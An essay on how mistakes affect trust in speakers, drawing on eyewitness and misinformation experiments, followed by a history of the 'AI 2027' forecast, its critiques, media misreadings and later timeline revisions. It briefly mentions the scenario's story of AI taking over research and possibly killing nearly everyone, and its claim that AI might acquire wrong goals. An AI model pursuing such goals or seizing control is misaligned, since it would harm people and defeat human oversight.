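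People judge an error differently when anyone would have made it. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reported this in 2008, and Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated the experiment online with 108 people. Two witnesses disagreed about which car had caused an accident. Both named the same man as a passenger in one of the cars, but only one was confident in the identification. Participants rated each witness's credibility three times, on a scale from 1 to 6, as they learned more.

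| What participants had just learned | Confident witness | Unsure witness |
|---|---|---|
| The testimony | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| Both witnesses named the wrong passenger | 2.67 | 4.10 |
| The real passenger was the man's identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 |

The share of people who believed the confident witness's account of who caused the accident over the other account fell from 63 percent to 22 percent after his error was revealed, then returned to 63 percent after he had a good excuse. The error was about a passenger's identity, so it changed what people believed about the main question despite having no bearing on it. The confident witness did end up slightly less credible than he began, a lasting loss that the 2008 experiment hadn't found.

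Pozzi and Mazzarella then tried the reverse with 109 other people. Both witnesses named the right passenger, but security footage showed that the passenger had his back to them the whole time. The confident witness's credibility fell from 4.79 to 3.43 even though he was right, because he couldn't have known who the passenger was. The unsure witness's credibility hardly fell.

The leaflet's author states the Rotterdam story as fact. If he took it from a careful newspaper report that quoted the night manager, he's in much the same position as the witness who was fooled by the twin. If he heard it from a friend and didn't check, he claimed to know something he didn't, and Pozzi and Mazzarella's results suggest he would deserve and get some distrust even if the story happened to be true.

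Judging people by how well their confidence matches their accuracy takes effort. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults marked down informants for a mismatch, but five- and six-year-olds didn't. Adults also found this harder while doing a second task. A distracted reader may therefore notice how sure an author sounds without comparing that with the author's record.

### Mistakes about details that don't matter

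Lawyers often try to discredit witnesses by catching them in contradictions, even about details that hardly bear on the case. Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995), in *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*, tested how well this works by showing 100 students a 25-minute video, based on a real deposition, in which lawyers questioned a bank teller about an armed robbery.

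In one version the teller was consistent throughout. In another she contradicted her earlier statements on four central details, all about the robber's appearance, such as whether he was clean-shaven. In a third she contradicted herself on four peripheral details, such as the model of his car and whether he was carrying a bag or a briefcase. The last version included all eight contradictions. For each contradiction, the lawyer asked whether she had previously given a different answer, and she admitted that she had.

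| Contradictions | Witness's credibility (0 to 6) | Students who voted to convict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.12 | 8 of 25 |
| Four peripheral | 1.88 | 5 of 25 |
| Four central | 1.96 | 3 of 25 |
| Four of each | 0.88 | 2 of 25 |

Getting the briefcase wrong hurt the witness's credibility as much as getting the robber's face wrong. But only central contradictions significantly reduced convictions. Of the 50 students who saw peripheral contradictions, 7 convicted, compared with 11 of the 50 who didn't, and the sample is too small to rule out an effect.

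The witness with four peripheral contradictions gave 43 details in all. Four errors in 43 claims would be a good record for an author under the earlier calculation, in which a careful author would make about two and a careless one about 13. But the students knew only that nobody had challenged the other 39 details, not whether they were right. Still, readers of a newspaper correction are in the same position.

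Contradictions don't always have this effect. Berman and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lindsay and others, published in 1986, in which a witness first said that the criminal was blonde and then identified a woman with dark hair. This contradiction concerned a very central detail, but it made no significant difference to the verdicts. One possible reason is that a single contradiction isn't enough. Another is that Lindsay's case was stronger to begin with, since 43 percent of jurors convicted when the witness was consistent, compared with 32 percent for the bank teller. A third experiment, by Leippe and Romanczyk, is consistent with this explanation, since inconsistency reduced the credibility of a six-year-old witness but not that of an adult.

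If contradictions mostly hurt witnesses whom jurors already doubt, then a small mistake should hurt a volunteer with a leaflet more than it hurts a famous scientist. This is only a guess from three experiments that differed in many other ways. Berman and Cutler later found that every kind of inconsistency they tested reduced convictions (*Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decision Making*, 1996). Outright contradictions reduced them more than details the witness first mentioned in court.

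Peripheral details can also win undeserved trust. In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes an experiment published with Elizabeth Loftus in 1989. Students read about a criminal case in which one witness said that the defendant was guilty and another said that he wasn't. In one version, the defence witness remembered the culprit dropping "a few store items", and in the other, a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. When the prosecution witness admitted that she couldn't remember the items, 47 percent of students convicted after reading the vague version and only 6 percent after the detailed one. When nobody asked her about the items, the extra detail had no significant effect. Bell adds that minor details had no significant effect on judgments of honesty in four later studies, so the 41-point gap is probably an extreme result.

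The students seem to have reasoned that a witness who remembers the sweets must also remember the face. In 1981 Gary Wells and Michael Leippe found the opposite, that witnesses who identified a culprit correctly were worse at remembering peripheral details. Cutler, Penrod and Martens (1987), in *The Reliability of Eyewitness Identification*, found the same with people who watched a video of a staged robbery. This is probably because someone studying the robber's face isn't looking at the rest of the room. Berman and colleagues also mention research by Fisher and Cutler in which a witness's inconsistencies didn't predict whether the identification was accurate. So the mock jurors who turned against the bank teller were relying on a poor indicator of accuracy.

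The witness studies give us reason not to assume that someone who is good with small facts must be good at the main question. They don't imply that a researcher who misremembers when a company was founded has probably been thinking harder about alignment. A witness gets a few seconds and can't look everywhere at once, whereas an author has months, chooses which details to print, and can look them up. A wrong detail in a book is therefore better evidence of carelessness than one in a witness's memory of a robbery.

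### Is trust easier to lose than to win?

*Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, makes the best-known case that trust is easier to lose than to gain. It reports a study in which 103 students imagined living near a large nuclear power plant and rated how much each of 45 possible news stories would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news generally lowered trust much more than good news raised it.

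Some of this reaction is reasonable. At the earlier error rates of 5 percent for careful authors and 30 percent for careless ones, each error multiplies the odds that an author is careless by six, while each correct claim divides them by only about 1.36. It takes about six correct claims to offset one error.

The comparison is also uneven. A serious accident at a nuclear plant is a bigger event than a year without one, so students could rate it as more important without being especially sensitive to bad news. People may also give more weight to news that fits what they already think. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news had the bigger effect overall, as Slovic had found, but the pattern depended partly on people's existing attitudes to the technology. Slovic's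 result is therefore a reasonable guide to how undecided people will react to a mistake, but a worse guide for people who have already taken a side.

### Mistakes that change very little

Supporters often vote for a politician even after journalists correct the politician's false statements. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017, *Processing Political Misinformation*) showed people true and false statements that Donald Trump had made during the campaign, then told them which were which. Trump's supporters believed the false statements less after the correction, but their voting preferences didn't change.

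In *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar* (Swire-Thompson and colleagues, 2020), some of the same researchers later varied how many of a politician's statements were false. When people saw equal numbers of true and false statements, the corrections didn't affect their feelings about the politician. When the false ones far outnumbered the true ones, people liked the politician less, whether Republican or Democrat, but the change was extremely small. These voters took some account of the proportion of errors, as they should under the rational model, but gave it little weight.

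People can also keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some students they had done very well and others they had done badly, then revealed that the scores had been fixed in advance. Students who had received high scores still thought they were better at the task than students who had received low ones. The students had probably thought of reasons for their success or failure, and learning that the scores were fixed didn't remove those reasons.

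Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. People remembered the correction, but many still brought up the paint and gas when they had to explain features of the fire.

So the false story about the Rotterdam warehouse could leave readers too worried about AI. The commuter may remember that the door handle was frozen and still picture a machine that locks people in whenever he hears "misalignment". The author would then keep some of the benefit of a story he has withdrawn. Likewise, if a critic accuses the author of inventing the story and then admits that the author copied it in good faith, some readers will still think the author is a liar.

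### Why the reactions differ

Mock jurors nearly always have little besides the witness to go on. Trump's supporters had reasons to back him that didn't depend on whether a particular statement was true, such as his party, his policies and their dislike of his opponent. People who already have a view about AI are more like the voters. Someone who has worried about it for ten years won't stop because of a mistake about a door handle, and someone who thinks the subject is nonsense had no trust to lose. The commuter, who has only the leaflet to go by, is more like the jurors.

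The experiments also measured different outcomes. Contradictions about peripheral details clearly damaged the bank teller's credibility, but their effect on the verdict was too small to detect. Corrections reduced belief in Trump's statements but didn't affect votes. In both cases, errors affected people's opinion of what they had just heard more than their decision. So if a survey found that readers trusted an author less after a mistake, that wouldn't show they had changed their minds about AI.

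The car accident seems to be an exception, since the error about the passenger changed whom most people believed. But those participants had to choose between two witnesses who had seemed similarly credible at first, so a moderate loss of trust was enough to reverse the choice. Viewers of a televised debate about AI also choose between two speakers, so a mistake by the pessimist may lead undecided viewers to side with the sceptic, even if they would have forgiven the same mistake in a lecture.

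People also have to notice an error before it can damage their trust. The lawyer in Berman and colleagues' video stopped at every contradiction and made the witness admit it. Outside a courtroom, opponents with a motive to look for errors are the most likely to point them out, and their audience already tends to agree with them.

The last difference is how the speaker came to be wrong. The identical twin case shows that people forgive an error when the speaker had good evidence. A lie should do more damage than carelessness, for the reasons courts have given, but none of these experiments compares an honest error with a lie.

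### From mock juries to AI risk

Most of these studies used students, and nearly all measured reactions within minutes. The weak arguments in Obermaier and Koch's experiments were true and dull, while many doubtful claims about AI are vivid and sometimes false. Mock jurors must also hear all the evidence and give a verdict, whereas people reading about AI can stop at any time and needn't decide anything.

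Penrod and Cutler (1989), in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, explain why mock trials may exaggerate the effects they study. When an experiment varies only one or two things about a trial, little else in the trial can make jurors' judgments differ. In one such experiment, a witness's confidence accounted for half of the variation in whether jurors believed the testimony. A real trial contains many more influences, so each one matters less. Penrod and Cutler varied ten things at once in their own videotaped trial, which they showed to 321 students and 129 experienced or eligible jurors. Confidence still influenced the mock jurors, while factors that affect whether a witness is right did not. This is some evidence that the influence of confidence doesn't depend on an artificially simple trial.

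For AI, the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. An overconfident mistake will probably damage trust in a speaker more than a hedged one, and clearly weak arguments are unlikely to help. There is no good basis for estimating what share of its readers a campaign would lose over a false anecdote.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) came closer to the subject in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they read. This is good evidence against critics' frequent claim that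 talk of extinction distracts the public from present-day problems, at least for the short time after someone reads a headline.

The headlines contained no mistakes for participants to discover, so the experiments can't show what happens to a reader's concern when part of a warning turns out to be false. An experimenter could test this with the leaflet by giving one group only its first paragraph, a second group the whole leaflet, and a third group the whole leaflet followed by the reporter's correction. All three groups would rate how likely each premise was and how far they trusted the author, and a month later the experimenter would offer them a second leaflet to read. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the date, the story and the survey figure help before anyone finds a mistake. Comparing the second and third would show how much the correction reduces belief in the premises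 as well as trust in the author.

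## Forecasts with dates and what happened to them

A forecast with a date is easy to remember and hold against whoever made it. Forecasters spread their probabilities over many years, but a title or headline reduces them to a single year. When the forecasters later revise those probabilities, the date appears to slip, and people who doubted the danger all along treat that as a refutation. All of this happened to "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project's scenario, within nine months. The forecasts then moved back towards 2027, which showed that some critics had declared the scenario a failure too early.

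### The year in the title

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had earned some attention with an earlier forecast. In 2021 he predicted the next five years of AI, and his predictions held up well enough that OpenAI hired him in 2022. He did expect AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, three years later than it did. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project.

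"AI 2027" appeared in April 2025. In its story, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. Readers choose between an ending in which nearly everyone dies in 2030 and one in which people narrowly keep control. Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, announced it on Astral Codex Ten in *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had later medians, so Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th percentile fast scenario.

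A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be well before her median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50 percent. Suppose she gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in each of 2029 and 2030, with the other 45 percent spread over later years or never. Her most likely year is 2027, although she thinks there's an 80 percent chance that AGI won't arrive that year, and her median is 2030. If she called her forecast "AGI 2027", the title would be defensible, but most people who saw it would misunderstand her.

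The details of the story caused a similar problem. Eli Lifland, one of the main authors, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the story would have been too calm if the team had chosen the most likely event at every point. If a very strange event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month, leaving it out looks sensible every month, but there is about a 52 percent chance that it happens at least once over two years. A realistic story therefore needs some unlikely events, and Lifland knew that each of them would give critics something to attack.

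### A physicist reads the code

The scenario came with research appendices and a computer model, and many readers thought the date came from these. The physicist titotal, who had criticised the nanotechnology scenario, read the code and wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The critique covers only the forecast of when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person.

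One version of the model used METR's *time horizons*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. The authors started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability and assumed that it would take 4.5 months to double. They then gave about 40 percent of their probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for an endless series of such doublings is finite:

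4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So the curve reaches infinity in about 2029, whatever task length it starts from. That date would be the same even if the AI systems of 2025 could only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond. titotal found that the curve's value for 2030 is a complex number.

AI 2027 used the curve only up to a threshold, so the fact that the curve reaches infinity doesn't invalidate the forecast by itself. titotal's better objection was that AI 2027 gave hardly any reason to choose this curve over others. titotal fitted the same data, only 11 points, equally well with a different curve, which implied a time horizon of a few months in 2030. Six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere between 2026 and 2035, or never. titotal also discovered that a graph AI 2027's authors had been sharing, in which a smooth line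 ran through past AI systems and into the future, hadn't come from their model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and awarded a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph didn't represent the model properly. They also dropped one of their arguments that progress was accelerating, which was that companies now release AI systems sooner after training them. Titotal had pointed out that these shorter delays make progress look faster from outside than it is, which counts against acceleration. But they didn't accept that the criticism invalidated their conclusion. Their revised model gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, and it still gave a chance of about 25 to 40 percent that they would arrive by the end of 2027.

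The critique contained a peripheral error of its own, which did the rest of it no harm. titotal had said the write-up left out a parameter, then found it in a table and apologised. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, praised the critique but defended using imperfect models to make decisions. That's reasonable if people know how much of the model is judgement. Experienced forecasters' intuitions are evidence, but of a different sort from a trend in the data, and a reader who mistook them for a trend had good reason to feel misled about the date. None of this was evidence against the scenario's claims about what misaligned AI would do, which titotal hadn't examined.

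### "Somewhat slower"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after heavy advance publicity, and many users found it disappointing. In November, Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. He added that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published it and had since become a bit longer. His own estimate was around 2030, with lots of uncertainty.

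People who had read only the title were baffled. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon and responded "bro what". Critics were pleased. Marcus said in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that he had warned all along that it was fiction. He then made his own dated forecast, that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was".

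Two White House officials drew a broader conclusion from the apparent slowdown. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now "effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reproduces the opening of a December 2025 article for *MIT Technology Review*, quotes both men.

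The article drew on interviews with 20 people who work on AI safety. Most had slightly lengthened their timelines in the past year, and some were relieved to have more time. Stuart Russell said the case for worry "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said AGI within 30 years would still be reason enough to have many people working on safety. Kokotajlo called the officials' remarks "deranged and/or dishonest".

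Krishnan had a point about policy, since a government that has been hurrying because of a forecast date should ask whether the forecast was sound. But nobody could have proved by the end of 2025 that a prediction for 2027 would fail. Kokotajlo had moved his estimate by a couple of years, and he still thought there was an even chance of AGI by about 2030.

### How two and a half years became seven

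At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, which several newspapers covered in January. The *Guardian* story, which also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), from the business magazine *Inc.*, opened by claiming that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, then said that he now expected superintelligence in 2034. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) said that he had pushed the doomer scenario back to 2030.

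AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) responds that the forecasters had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Several newspapers had compared their old *most likely* year with a new *median*. When the median is later than the most likely year, this comparison shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. A forecaster with a most likely year of 2027 and a median of 2030 could repeat both numbers a year later, and a journalist who compared the old most likely year with the new median would report a three-year delay. Several newspapers had also mixed up the forecasters. The project's website showed results for Lifland's settings by default, and reporters attributed them to Kokotajlo, whose timelines were shorter.

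The post also listed the dates by which each man had thought AGI was 50 percent likely. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

| When he made the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | none on record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | none on record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
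| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between the scenario's publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years. Readers of *Inc.* would have thought it moved by seven. Krishnan remarked that "timelines keep expanding," and they did expand in 2025, but the table shows that Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier by more than 40 years between 2018 and 2022. His two earliest figures are rough because the project worked them out from the probability he had given for 2040. Toner described the same shift toward earlier dates across the whole field, where people once expected AGI in many decades and now mostly expect it within 20 years.

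The journalists made mistakes, but the authors had made those mistakes easy. The year they put in the title was no longer any author's median, and they admitted that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

### Marking the scenario

AI 2027 contained many checkable predictions for 2025. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. By July, with more data, they thought 75 percent was closer.

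The predictions missed in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best AI system would score 85 percent on a test of fixing software by the middle of 2025, but the actual score was 74.5 percent. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion.

You can adjust a scenario's dates to the actual pace of events by dividing the time from publication by that pace. If the scenario puts an event 20 months after publication and the world moves at 65 percent of the scenario's speed, the event should come after 20 / 0.65, or about 31 months. On that basis, the events the scenario places in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected computing power to grow more slowly later on, which moved their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

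It's fair to be suspicious of forecasters who grade their own predictions, but these two published the full list. Weighting every prediction equally would have given 75 percent in February. They averaged by category instead, because they thought that was a better measure, and got the lower figure.

One of their results vindicated titotal. Time horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model in which progress matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph they had shared. Anyone who checked the forecast against that graph would have thought progress was falling well short of it, when progress was slightly ahead. The graph was a decorative claim, drawn to give a rough sense of the model, and its error made the forecast look worse than it was.

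A good match over one year doesn't show that the forecast used the right curve, because titotal's six curves stay close together at first and diverge widely later.

### Back to 2027

The forecasts began to get shorter in April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the *Automated Coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months, down from his earlier estimate of 5.5. He had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

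In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) again reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and estimated that the world was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. This time they also gave full ranges. Lifland put a 10 percent chance on an Automated Coder by June 2027, 50 percent by January 2030 and 90 percent by October 2070. A single year represents a forecast like this badly, because the gap between his 50 and 90 percent dates is about 16 times as long as the gap between his 10 and 50 percent dates.

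METR's November report on Anthropic found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculating that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This put the real world five months ahead of "AI 2027".

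All of them now thought that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

This was another failed forecast, in the opposite direction. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings had given a probability below 4 percent to an acceleration this large by November. Such a surprise counts against a forecaster, as a two-year delay does. Lifland and colleagues openly acknowledged the failure and offered guesses about what their model had got wrong.

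Revising in both directions is a good sign. A forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next month should raise it now, so an ideal forecaster's revisions look random. Kokotajlo's don't quite look random, because nearly all his revisions in 2025 moved his forecast later and all those in 2026 moved it earlier. This suggests he was reacting to news a little slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, had the same complaint about the general response to METR's report. He thought many people should have changed their minds months before, when the companies themselves were describing the acceleration.

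The title of the November post continued "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The forecasters chose this title themselves, although they had explained in January that they had never confidently predicted a year. They also attached a condition that people will probably forget. If companies or governments slow AI down, superhuman researchers may not arrive in 2027, and that wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.

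### Tadepalli's objection

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but two weeks later he had doubts. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) first points out that METR's evidence is about AI speeding up AI research, which doesn't address a disagreement over timelines. People with long timelines often accept that this speedup will happen, but think progress in other kinds of work will have to wait for data that nobody can collect quickly.

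He also thought that AI accounted for less of the speedup. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company would naturally give its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive. He calculated that if this computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast.

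Tadepalli also thought the estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers looked far too high. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. His explainer had used a more cautious figure of 7, and he worked out that a company whose researchers really were 7 times as fast would rather lose 98 percent of them than give up its AI. He doubted that anyone at Anthropic believed this. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to keep AI, which implies that it makes them about 1.3 times as fast.

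The last comparison is weaker than it looks because it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. OpenAI asked researchers what they would sacrifice to keep the newest AI instead of that older model, which was already useful. Tadepalli acknowledges that the true speed-up was probably higher than 1.3. But his first point doesn't depend on these numbers. Even someone who accepts every figure in METR's report needs a separate reason to believe that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that is superhuman at everything else.

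Mowshowitz took a position between them. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were treating 2027 as the default. He thought a plan was bad if it needed more time than 2027 allows, or if it depended on something dramatic happening that year.

### Who was too slow

"AI 2027" predicted slightly more progress in 2025 than occurred. In October 2026 Todd scored the previous 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone else had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd calculated that you would have done well to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

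| Forecast | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | "AI 2027": $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |
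| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024: median about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd concluded that "AI 2027" was among the most accurate forecasts of the period. He judged his own forecast harshly, because he had given only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus did worse. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

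Some forecasts of slow progress were right. Todd and most of the others expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's scores come mostly from tests and revenue, which are easier to measure than whether AI can do a whole job.

Anthropic made one of the boldest forecasts, and its date hasn't passed. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave this a chance of about 6 percent. He proposed judging the prediction a failure if AI systems plainly can't automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office work by the start of July 2027.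 He guessed that Anthropic meant about a 50 percent chance, in which case one miss shouldn't count heavily against it, but he wanted the company to admit a miss.

Greenblatt doubted Anthropic's date mainly because METR's long-running trend was too slow to meet it. The trend implied that AI would be able to complete three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. According to Todd, AI reached that point in April. Anthropic may still miss its date, and 6 percent may have been a sensible estimate when Greenblatt made it, but progress was eight months ahead of the trend he relied on.

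One of the company's shorter-term forecasts has already failed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a sceptical essay, calls this forecast "dead wrong". The missed deadline is a reason to discount his next one, and Todd's rule for company leaders gives a rough idea of how much, but it's a poor reason to think that AI will never write that much code.

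### Fast is different from dangerous

Marcus, Sacks and Krishnan accused the forecasters of overconfidence, but they were overconfident too. In 2025, they announced the result of a forecast about 2027. The forecasters may still turn out to be wrong, and probably will if Tadepalli is right, but the critics could not have known that then.

Even if the scenario had been badly wrong about the speed of AI progress, that would be little evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Its dates came from extrapolating time horizons and similar measures, while its claim that AI might end up with the wrong goals came mostly from reasoning about how companies train it. The NESS (2026), a blog by sceptics of pseudoscience, suggested adding 20 years to the scenario and asking whether that makes you feel much better.

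The same reasoning applies when "AI 2027" is right about speed, though its supporters are less likely to mention this. Company leaders who think AI will go well and Kokotajlo, who fears that it will kill everyone, both expected fast progress, so the fast progress of 2026 doesn't show which of them is right about what comes next. The $65 billion in revenue makes the paper's financial forecast look cautious, but it isn't evidence that AI will attack anyone in 2030.

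### Crying wolf

Some people who worry about AI anticipated the backlash. In the spring of 2023, when famous scientists were signing statements about extinction, one advocate warned colleagues that they might have succeeded too early. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. He feared that by 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly, just as the period of real danger was beginning, and that politicians who had risked their reputations on the issue wouldn't do so again. He advised saying clearly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and that the work had to start early because it would take a long time.

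Another participant replied that AI would be so impressive by 2033 that few people would think the warnings had been foolish. Someone else answered that impressive and useful AI would seem harmless and make the warnings look worse. Both views have since gained some support. Officials dismissed the danger in late 2025 after one disappointing product, and a year later AI's progress was alarming people again.

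Marcus, writing from outside the movement, argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who said AGI was close had given AI companies free publicity and made governments want the technology more. He feared "a boy-who-cried wolf situation" when real AGI arrives. He isn't against preparing for AGI, and he wrote that even 10 to 20 years would not be a lot of time.

The boy in the fable is lying, but people now accuse anyone who warns of a disaster that doesn't happen of "crying wolf". *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that this is a mistake. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, it's worth raising the alarm whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 percent. A shepherd who follows this rule perfectly could give 99 false alarms for every real wolf. The essay recommends keeping proper records of people's predictions and scoring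 them, instead of mocking people every time a danger they warned about doesn't arrive.

A reader replied, in the discussion of *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, that the shepherd's neighbours are involved too, and they don't own the sheep. For them a lost flock might be only 10 times as bad as a wasted night, so they should get out of bed only if the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. If 5 percent of the shepherd's alarms are real, he is right to keep shouting even though his neighbours are right to stop coming. Something similar can happen between a researcher who thinks any chance of extinction justifies a warning and a minister who has to pay for the response.

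The essay's defence works for people who said that the danger was unlikely but serious. It doesn't help anyone who said that the danger would certainly arrive on a particular date. It also doesn't quite fit "AI 2027", which presented fast progress as likely and so can't be defended as a warning about a remote possibility. "AI 2027" can instead be defended on the grounds that it published probabilities that anyone can check.

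### What false alarms do to people

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which officially include warnings where the tornado arrives at a different time from the one predicted. By that standard, a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 would count as a false alarm if superintelligence arrived in 2031.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) studied tornadoes across the United States between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in places where a higher share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. The paper also found that the weather service couldn't save lives by issuing more warnings and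 accepting more false alarms, because the harm from the false alarms would cancel out the benefit of the extra warnings.

Other researchers have struggled to find the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern states and matched their answers with county warning records. The actual share of false alarms didn't predict whether people had taken shelter or other precautions. Respondents didn't know this share and, on average, overestimated the accuracy of warnings. Those who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take precautions.

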